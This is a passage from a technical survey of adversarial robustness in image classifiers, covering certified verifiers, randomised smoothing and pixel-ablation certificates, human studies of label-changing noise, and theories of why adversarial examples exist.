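The hull bound works better inside CoVerD's groups, and it lets the verifier use larger ones. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this on ten images per network, with the largest number of changed pixels that CoVerD's developers had tried. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. "PGD" in a network's name means that the network was adversarially trained. The speed-ups compare total running times on robust images.

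| Dataset | Network | Changed pixels | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200 PGD, fully connected | 4 | 4.7 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 6 | 5.8 |
| MNIST | ConvMed PGD | 5 | 3.0 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 3 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall PGD | 5 | 3.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMed PGD | 4 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall PGD | 3 | 1.4 |

The speed-ups range from 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures exclude images on which the original CoVerD always reached its five-hour limit, so they understate the gain. On ConvSmall, the new version finished three such images in 72 to 148 minutes each.

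*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) generalised this method. CoVerD requires all the changed pixels to lie inside a group, while FocusBranch can require only some of them to. With four changed pixels, for example, it might consider every case in which at least two lie in a given group. The bound then adds the two largest contributions from the group to the two largest among all remaining pixels. If the bound is inconclusive, FocusBranch splits the group or, once the group contains only the required pixels, adds one more pixel to it.

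A comparison of the verifiers used 740 cases with five changed pixels, based on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images that no known attack had broken. With 30 minutes per case, FocusBranch proved 641 cases, CoVerD with the hull bound proved 375, and the original CoVerD proved 100. Some of the gain comes from processing many cases at once on the graphics card, especially for convolutional networks. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 57 percent of cases.

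### Certificates from Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing avoids having to analyse a network by building a new classifier from it. The new classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation only slightly changes which noisy images are likely, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

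If the winning class has probability p above one half and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, not the original network, and it can also fix the answer on images that people would relabel.

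The program can only estimate p from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), existing methods typically keep this chance below 0.1 percent but need thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier noise-adapting methods by a relative 15.6 percent at radius 0.5, 20.0 percent at 0.75 and 15.7 percent at 1.0. Its classifier, like others that have set records for ℓ2 certificates, removes much of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved results further by training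 the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors.

### Certificates from removing pixels

Gaussian noise suits limits on a perturbation's ℓ2 norm. For perturbations that change only a few pixels, Levine and Feizi instead keep k random pixels and replace the rest with a symbol for "missing", which the network can distinguish from any real colour (*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, 2019). The classifier again takes a vote over many such samples.

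If an attacker changes t of the image's d pixels, a sample that contains none of them is the same as before. The chance that a sample contains at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(d − t, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. No class's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so the answer is safe if the winner's share exceeds 0.5 + Δ. For an MNIST image with k = 45 and t = 8, Δ is about 0.38, and the winner needs about 88 percent of the vote. At t = 12, Δ passes 0.5, so at this setting even a unanimous vote could certify at most 11 pixels.

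The table gives the settings with the best median certificates. The median counts misclassified images as failures.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |

Without smoothing, the same network designs reach about 93 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76 percent on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attacked the MNIST classifier and needed to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, so its true median robustness is between 8 and 31 pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still described random removal, with later improvements, as the leading certified defence against ℓ0 noise, but found that the original guarantees were often loose when many pixels change.

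### How far certificates fall short of attacks

To cover all dense noise of up to 8/255, an ℓ2 ball must have a radius of about 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image. Sun and colleagues highlight gains at radii up to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet.

Certified ℓ1 norms are also much smaller than the 12 or 24 that attacks commonly use. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists an earlier smoothing method that certifies 29.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 norm of 3. The paper's own method reaches 76.1 percent, but it replaces the network with a local linear approximation, so the guarantee depends on the approximation's accuracy.

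Sparse attacks on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers commonly change 20 pixels. FocusBranch's only CIFAR-10 test allowed three changed pixels, and it proved robustness in four of five cases. For 25 changed pixels, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that random removal gives certified accuracy of at most 13.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 percent on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, Zhong and colleagues trained a network that kept 55.3 percent accuracy when attacks could change ten pixels, but that figure comes from running attacks and does not prove that others would fail.

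Better proofs can't close all of this gap, because some classifiers really are fragile. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network withstood searches for five-pixel attacks on only about 5 percent of images, so no sound verifier could certify it on a larger share.

On small greyscale images, attacks and proofs together now settle most cases. The 11 networks in FocusBranch's five-pixel comparison correctly classified 1,058 images, counting an image once for each network that classified it correctly. Known attacks broke 30 percent of these and FocusBranch certified 61 percent as robust, leaving 9 percent unresolved.

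## When the noise changes the correct answer

A certificate is useful only if the correct answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. If noise within the set turns an image of a 3 into a 5, the certificate guarantees an invariance failure, because the classifier will still answer "3".

### Different pictures with identical scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for such errors without limiting the size of the change. They used an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn that list back into the image. In their ImageNet version, 1,000 of these numbers are class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from photograph A with the remaining numbers from photograph B, then ran the network backwards. The resulting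 image looked like B but had exactly A's scores.

The invertible network had an error rate of 29.5 percent on ImageNet, close to the 30.4 percent of ResNet-18, a common classifier. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't run backwards, but a gradient search found images with completely different content that it gave nearly the same scores.

The researchers blame the usual training loss. It rewards scores that predict the label, so once a few features do this well, the network gains little from using the others. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that indicated the digit's class. The networks learned to label these images without error. On test digits without the extra pixel, a ResNet mislabeled 73.8 percent and an invertible network 57.1 percent. A modified loss that discourages the invertible network from leaving class information in the unused numbers reduced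 that network's error rate to 34.7 percent.

These networks depended too much on one pixel and too little on the shape of the digit. The starting image determines whether an error counts as a sensitivity failure or an invariance failure. Suppose an altered image shows a 5, but a classifier labels it "3". This is a sensitivity failure if the tester started from a 5 that the classifier had labelled correctly, and an invariance failure if the tester started from a 3.

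Testing for only one kind of failure can miss serious faults. In an example from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), every input is a point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. It calculates the point's distance from the centre ignoring ten of the coordinates, which hardly affects its accuracy on ordinary points.

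An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier outputs "inner". Moving a point along the inner sphere never makes the classifier output "outer", because ignoring coordinates can only make a point seem closer to the centre. A search for sensitivity failures that starts from inner points therefore finds none. But an attacker can lengthen an inner point in the ignored coordinates until it is on the outer sphere, and the classifier will still output "inner".

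### Why no budget rules out both failures

Without a size limit, invariance failures are trivial to find. Given a correctly labelled 8, an attacker could replace it with any other digit that the classifier happens to mistake for an 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for invariance failures within the budgets that noise tests use. For an image x, they define the smallest change that gives it a different label as

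ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a definite label other than O(x) }

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns an MNIST 3 into a 5. Moving the same 3 a few pixels sideways changes many more pixels, but it is still a 3. A classifier that labels the original 3 correctly and keeps its answer under every change of up to 20 pixels must also call the 5 a 3. A test with a smaller limit doesn't require this mistake, but it also doesn't cover the shifted 3, which the classifier may get wrong.

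The same argument applies whenever an image is closer to one with a different label than to some image with the same label. If the budget is large enough to include the differently labelled image, every classifier that passes the test has an invariance failure. If the budget is smaller, sensitivity failures remain possible, although a good classifier might still avoid them. Choosing a separate budget for each image doesn't help, because the conflict already arises for a single image.

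The conflict would disappear under a measure of distance that was aligned with the oracle, meaning that it placed every image closer to all images with its own label than to any other image. As noted earlier, an aligned distance would give a perfect classifier. The researchers prove that the reverse also holds, so building one is as hard as building the other. Given a perfect classifier f, one could define

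dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

which is aligned. This equivalence rules out an easy route to a perfect measure. It doesn't rule out an imperfect one that keeps nearly all labels unchanged within a modest budget, which is all that a practical test needs.

For photographs, the pixel norm of a change is clearly not a reliable guide to whether the correct label changes. Tramèr's group replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, compared with about 12 for changing every pixel by 8/255. Random noise with the same norm as the pineapple change was imperceptible. Small objects cause the same problem under an ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels, since 900 pixels are enough to paint over anything that fits into a 30-by-30 square.

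### Turning one digit into another

To find out how often noise that changes the correct label fits within the usual budgets, the researchers created such noise for MNIST. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which classifiers withstood large budgets. Their sparse method doesn't use a classifier.

1. Take the training images with other labels, leaving out the 20 percent that are least typical.
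2. Make altered copies by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanting them by up to 20 percent and resizing them by up to 50 percent.
3. Choose the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it shows a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these pixels into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
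6. Use a generative model, which estimates how plausible an image is as a given digit, to choose among the candidates.

Step 2 aligns the digits because a 3 in a different position would differ from the 8 almost everywhere. Clustering then separates incidental differences in how the two digits are drawn from the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The paper's example needed only one of the three clusters. On average, choosing among clusters halved the number of changed pixels.

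The dense method also aligns training images with the original, but it targets particular labels, such as a 4 or a 7 when the original is a 1. It then moves each pixel as far towards the chosen image as the limit allows. One of the researchers altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced this limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. Each automated method produced 100 images.

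| Images | Share with a new agreed label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Sparse, automated | 55% |
| Dense, up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Dense, up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Dense, up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Dense, up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful sparse changes altered a median of 25 pixels. That is about 3 percent of the image, but a lot for a digit with only about 100 bright pixels. The paper also reports 34 sparse images that kept their original label and 18 on which people disagreed. With the 55 successes, the total is 107 instead of 100, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

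As with attacks on classifiers, a failed attempt doesn't prove that no suitable noise exists. At 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37 percent of images, while a person with an editor succeeded on 88 percent. The sparse method may also have missed label changes or used more pixels than necessary. The best sparse defences already withstand changes of about this size. The attack on Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier, for example, had to change a median of 31 pixels.

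Kotyan and Vargas's argument that ℓ0 and ℓ∞ limits keep images recognisable therefore holds only when the limits are small enough. The altered digits are often perfectly recognisable as a different digit from the original.

### How classifiers labelled the altered digits

The next table compares two measurements, in percent, for six MNIST classifiers. "Under attack" is the usual robust accuracy against an attack that may change up to 25 pixels or change every pixel by up to 0.3. "With people" is how often the classifier gave the new label on automated images that people had relabelled. ABS compares an image with a generative model of each digit, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The sparse Fourier defence was designed for ℓ0 noise.

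| Classifier | Sparse: under attack | Sparse: with people | Dense: under attack | Dense: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 80 | 0 | 33 |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 45 | 38 | 8 | 19 |
| ABS | 43 | 58 | 8 | 14 |
| Binary-ABS | 63 | 47 | 77 | 0 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ noise | 0 | 56 | 92 | 0 |
| Trained on ℓ2 noise | 40 | 27 | 1 | 5 |

The undefended network failed on every image under both attacks, yet it agreed with people more often than any of the defended classifiers. The two classifiers that best withstood dense noise never gave the new label on densely altered images. Robustness and agreement with people were less closely related for sparse noise. ABS was slightly more robust than the network trained on ℓ2 noise but agreed with people about twice as often. The percentages for dense noise are based on few images, since people relabelled only about 20 of the 100.

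Robustness to dense noise can make a classifier miss a change in the correct answer. For example, if a classifier turns each pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5, raising a black pixel by 0.4 has no effect. The classifier would therefore miss a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 that turns a 1 into a 4. The network trained on ℓ∞ noise may have failed for a similar reason, because Tramèr and Boneh found that such training produced a threshold near 0.3.

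Tramèr and colleagues then trained two series of networks with increasing noise budgets, one on ℓ∞ noise and the other on ℓ1 noise as a substitute for sparse noise. In both series, larger training budgets led to less agreement with people on the relabelled images. A network trained on ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.2 kept only 6 percent accuracy under attacks of 0.3, so its robustness hardly extended past its training budget. On images altered by 0.3 or more, it also agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, so its excessive invariance did extend past that budget.

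They also tested a certified classifier, which Huan Zhang and colleagues had proved keeps the original label on at least 87 percent of MNIST test images under any dense noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that noise limit, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

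These figures follow almost directly from the human study, in which people relabelled 37 percent of the automated images and 88 percent of the hand-made ones, while the classifier nearly always kept its answer. The proof is correct, but at 0.4 the invariant requires the wrong behaviour on most digits.

### Features that are too robust

Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test images, which the researchers explain by the narrow range of images in a typical dataset. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost entirely black and white, so even a much larger collection of the same kind might not include the altered digits. A classifier can then rely on features that predict the label within the dataset and are hard to change, but don't determine what people see. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly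 predictive, and dense noise of 0.4 doesn't disrupt it.

They call these overly robust features, and illustrate them with a distribution whose labels are +1 and −1. The correct label is always the sign of the feature x₁, which is +0.5 or −0.5. Another feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2

The model also has d weak features, each with a mean of 1/√d times the label. In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5 percent of the time and is almost useless. People who collect a dataset tend to leave out unusual examples, and the model represents this with a k close to 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5 percent of the time.

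A classifier that looks only at x₂ is therefore about 95 percent accurate on the dataset, and no dense noise of up to 0.99 can change its answer. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the correct label, so an attacker with the same budget can make this classifier wrong on every input. The classifier would still get an excellent score on a test that checks only whether its answer stays the same.

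The most accurate classifier for this dataset has the opposite fault. In this model, a few labels are wrong, so x₁ doesn't predict the labels perfectly, and the classifier gains accuracy by also using the weak features. Dense noise of a size proportional to 1/√d can then change the classifier's answer without changing the correct label. One dataset can therefore encourage both faults, though we can't infer from this model how often real datasets do.

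The model also suggests a remedy: during training, vary the features that shouldn't matter. The researchers rotated and shifted MNIST digits by small amounts before adding dense noise. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on digits altered by up to 0.4. Training also became harder as the noise budget grew, as one would expect if the network had to treat some apparently mislabelled digits as correct. But the remedy worked only in part, because networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

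### Smaller budgets on natural images

MNIST is unusual because its noise budgets are so large. The standard dense budget for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth of the smaller MNIST budget in the human study. The method for altering digits also doesn't work as well on photographs, which are much harder to align pixel by pixel.

Noise not far above 8/255 can still change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter in which dense noise of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite a 16/255 pattern that could make a cat picture look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

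Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard CIFAR-10 budget. They trained a network that correctly classified 93.7 percent of unaltered test images and 73.7 percent under AutoAttack. Three team members then labelled the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that the network got wrong, and rated their confidence as high or low. They later labelled the original versions. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images, as a fourth rater.

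The people were right on about 64 percent of the altered images and about 89 percent of the originals. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy under attack would have been 90.5 percent. About three of the missing 9.5 percentage points come from images that people also got wrong without noise, since many of these small pictures are hard to recognise.

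The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of those, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

When people and the network agree on a new label, the network is arguably correct, because its answer changed along with the picture. The standard test still counts these images as failures. Excluding all invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5 percent.

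The number of invariance failures is unknown because they would be among the 7,371 images on which the network kept the original label, and the raters didn't see those images. The 90.5 percent figure also doesn't measure how well people withstand adversarial noise, because the attack targeted the network. Noise designed to mislead people might change more labels within the same budget. A larger group of independent raters would make the estimate more reliable.

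Bartoldson and colleagues separately predicted, from many training runs, that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited data and computing power. They regard the similarity to the human figure as support for the idea that people and models share a limit. But the prediction extrapolates far beyond those runs. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

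Their network still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, with 73.7 percent. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.3 percent under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1 percent. The 73.7 percent covers all 10,000 images, including the invalid ones, so 100 percent is not a sensible target.

All of this evidence about CIFAR-10 concerns dense noise, so it doesn't show how often sparse noise changes the correct label. The usual sparse test changes 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels. Scattered changes probably leave most trucks recognizable, but an attacker can also group the pixels together or place them along an important edge.

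### Whether pixel norms match what people see

Several groups have studied perception directly, mostly by asking people to compare images. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm from ℓ0 to ℓ∞ fitted human perception, so the mismatch affects limits on both sparse and dense noise. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms matched perception well, and half used them because earlier papers had.

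*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) showed 20 people an original picture with up to 20 altered versions and asked them to pick the five closest. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs. People's choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by ℓ1 norm. This suggests that the mismatch comes from the norm rather than from people lacking a shared standard.

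The studies disagree about what to use instead. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found ℓp norms unsuitable, but recommended existing measures of image quality. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested a well-known measure of image quality, the structural similarity index, and a distance based on a neural network's internal features, and found that neither matched human perception.

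*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a norm can overstate or understate how much a change affects what people see. Rotating a picture slightly has a large norm although people hardly notice it, while removing a few important edges has a small norm but can change what people see.

How similar two images look also doesn't determine whether they have the same label. A white dot on a photograph of a truck is easy to see, but the picture still shows a truck. A sparse test can therefore be fair even when its noise is obvious. The similarity studies show that norms are poor measures of visibility, but only experiments that ask people for labels can directly test the invariant's premise that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged.

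Real attackers may have no reason to keep their changes small. In a 2018 paper on the motives for this research, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued for a broader definition of adversarial examples to cover what matters for security. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, write over it or choose another picture, and gains nothing by keeping each pixel within 8/255 of an original. A norm-limited test covers only a small part of what such an attacker can do.

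### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Adversarial training might still bring a classifier's categories closer to people's, even if it uses a crude norm. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images on which robust classifiers disagree. They used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained on dense noise of up to 4/255.

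The images came from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers. For each pair of classifiers, an evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers until one classifier confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and the other gave a different one, such as "race car". The researchers made three images for every pair of classifiers and every ordered pair of labels from a set of eight, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

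Each classifier agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on adversarial images made against it. A person's choice matched the majority judgment of the other people who saw the same image 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50 percent even for images that all ten people labelled the same way.

The construction partly explains the 50 percent. On every image, the two classifiers give opposite answers, so a person who disagrees with one agrees with the other. The average over the four classifiers must therefore be 50 percent. The experiment shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A classifier with human-like categories would have stood out, because in a simulation where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier's agreement rose to between 85.5 and 87.9 percent.

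This limitation doesn't apply to results for classifiers that played no part in making the images. The researchers tested 17 more robust classifiers, which agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Among the 17, classifiers that were more accurate under attack did not tend to agree more with people.

These results are consistent with the classifiers' robustness scores. The search placed no norm limit on the images and did not start from photographs, so most of these images probably lie far outside the regions that adversarial training covers. The training used only ℓ∞ noise, and Reznik and colleagues leave open whether classifiers trained under other limits, including sparse ones, would agree more with people.

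In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied invariance far from the original image by searching for pictures that kept the score for a class, such as "cup", as steady as possible while differing as much as possible from a reference picture. They could measure this difference either in the pixels or in a middle or deep layer of the network. In one test, the pictures they found had a mean ℓ2 distance of 271 from their references, and the class score fell by about a third. The network had been adversarially trained with ℓ2 noise of at most 3.

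Twenty-five people tried to recognise such pictures, choosing from 12 categories. They did better on pictures from the adversarially trained network than on those from an ordinary one, whichever layer the search had used. With the trained network's pictures, they did best when the search had changed the pixels most and worst when it had changed the deep layer most. The order was reversed for the ordinary network, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank in the deeper layers.

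Adversarial training can make a network's distant invariances more like people's and still cause invariance failures where its budget is too large. On MNIST, it made networks agree with people less. The images there were within or near the training budgets, some of which were large enough to include noise that changes the correct label. Training a network to ignore all noise within such a budget teaches it to ignore those changes too. The budget of 3 for photographs is much smaller relative to the image, and the pictures that people judged were far outside it.

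Tausani and colleagues also examined a network trained on ℓ∞ noise, but they tested its pictures only on other networks. Recognition by those networks stayed high or even improved in the deeper layers. The study did not include networks trained on sparse noise. Their invariances might differ again, because such training teaches a network to ignore large changes to a few pixels.

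## What the two kinds of noise say about theories of adversarial examples

Researchers originally developed most theories of adversarial examples to explain why tiny changes across a whole image fool a network. Sparse noise tests these theories further, because a theory that relies on many small changes adding up may not explain the effect of a few large ones. The linear explanation accounts for both if some pixels have unusually large weights. Researchers have rarely tested the other theories on both kinds of noise, so several of the predictions below are inferences.

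### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial noise alters patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

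Their main experiment trains a network on images that all look mislabelled.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. Label the image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on images altered in this way, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

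If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should get about 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images right. It got 63.3 percent right when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7 percent when all images of a class had the same wrong label. The second result is stronger evidence that the perturbations are meaningful, because if dogs were always labeled as cats, a network that relied on the visible dogs would have learned to call every dog a cat.

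Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the set of allowed perturbations, so a feature can be fragile under one kind of noise and robust under the other. For example, a faint pattern spread over the whole image would presumably be fragile under dense noise, and a single informative pixel under sparse noise. The theory therefore allows both kinds of failure but doesn't predict which will be more common in a given dataset.

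The original experiment used ℓ2 noise. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated it with ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, and also added the perturbations to images of pure random noise. The table gives the new networks' percentage accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Training images | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits, random wrong labels | 28.4 | 92.9 | 89.1 |
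| MNIST | Digits, fixed wrong labels | 0.7 | 38.4 | 10.3 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 33.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, random wrong labels | 10.5 | 54.8 | 61.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, fixed wrong labels | 1.3 | 25.1 | 22.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 26.2 | 30.2 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, random wrong labels | 54.9 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, fixed wrong labels | 16.8 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
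| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.7 |

The 54.9 percent on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that sparse perturbations also carry information about classes. When the perturbations were added to real images, networks learned less from sparse ones than from dense ones. When they were added to random noise, which contains no visible digit or shirt to suggest a different answer, networks learned about as much from both kinds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The low scores in the other rows may therefore mean that the visible object outweighed the few changed pixels, not that those pixels carried no information. Kumano and colleagues suggest something similar for Fashion-MNIST. The three budgets also have no common scale, so differences in their sizes may explain part of the gap between columns.

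The same researchers proved a version of the claim for a network with one hidden layer, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. The network's decision boundary is linear, and an ℓ2 perturbation towards "cat" is a weighted sum of the training images, with cats added and other classes subtracted. When the training set is large, the proof covers only perturbations much smaller than the usual ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) extended the theory to wide two-layer networks.

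Fragile features would also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. In a test of five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network. Kotyan and Vargas found that sparse perturbations carried over to other networks less often than most dense ones. This might mean that sparse noise relies less on shared features, but the perturbations they compared also differed in size.

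Some adversarial noise doesn't fit the theory. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to other networks. A new network also can't learn to classify from them. Some of the features are meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

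### Boundaries that lie close to the data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) observe that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can separate the classes on this sheet but tilt so far that it runs close to the sheet elsewhere, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

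Suppose images have two pixels. The first is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and the second is always 0.5. A classifier that uses the sign of (x₁ − 0.5) makes no mistakes, and neither does one that uses the sign of (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5). Fooling the first classifier takes a change of more than 0.5 to the first pixel, but the second classifier's decision boundary is tilted, so a change of just over 0.05 to the second pixel can fool it. Accuracy on ordinary images can't reveal the tilt, because the second pixel never varies in them.

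Tanay and Griffin also used a simple example to argue that linear classifiers need not have adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To move an image to the decision boundary, one has to change all 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, or 2,500 of them by the full range. Both changes visibly alter the feature that defines the class.

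In experiments on MNIST 3s and 7s, regularisation, which penalises large weights, controlled how far the classifier's boundary tilted. Strong regularisation kept the boundary close to that of a classifier that compares each image with the average 3 and the average 7. Weak regularisation let the boundary tilt to fit the training data, which meant that much smaller changes could fool the classifier.

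Tanay and Griffin measured changes with the ℓ2 norm, so they didn't test the two kinds of noise separately. One inference from their account is that the direction of the boundary's tilt determines which kind works. If the boundary tilts along a faint pattern that covers the image, dense noise can cross it with only a small change to each pixel. If it tilts along one pixel that hardly varies in the training data, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, changing that pixel may be enough.

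A decision boundary can be close to most images and still be hard to cross with random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In a typical pair, a gradient attack fooled the network on about 90 percent of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images, with ℓ2 norms up to five times that of the smallest successful attack. At least one perturbation fooled the network on only 2.6 percent of the images. When the limit was ten times the smallest attack's norm, the figure was 41 percent. These random perturbations changed nearly every pixel value, so the experiment doesn't show how often random changes to a few pixels would cross the boundary.

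### What high dimension guarantees

Some theorists argue that high-dimensional geometry makes small, answer-changing perturbations unavoidable. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove such a result for every ℓp norm with a whole-number p, and for the ℓ0 count. It covers any classifier of n-by-n images with h colour channels and a finite number of brightness levels. The class must be non-empty and contain at most half of all possible images, which rules out at most one class. For any c > 0, the share of images in the class that withstand every perturbation of size

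(2 + c√h · n)^(1/max(p, 1))

is less than 2e^(−2c²).

The proof treats each possible image as a point and links two points if the images differ in one entry. In this network, any set that contains at most half the points has many neighbours outside it. If a large share of the images in a class could withstand a certain number of changed entries, every image within that many changes of them would also belong to the class. But there would be more of these images than the class contains, a contradiction.

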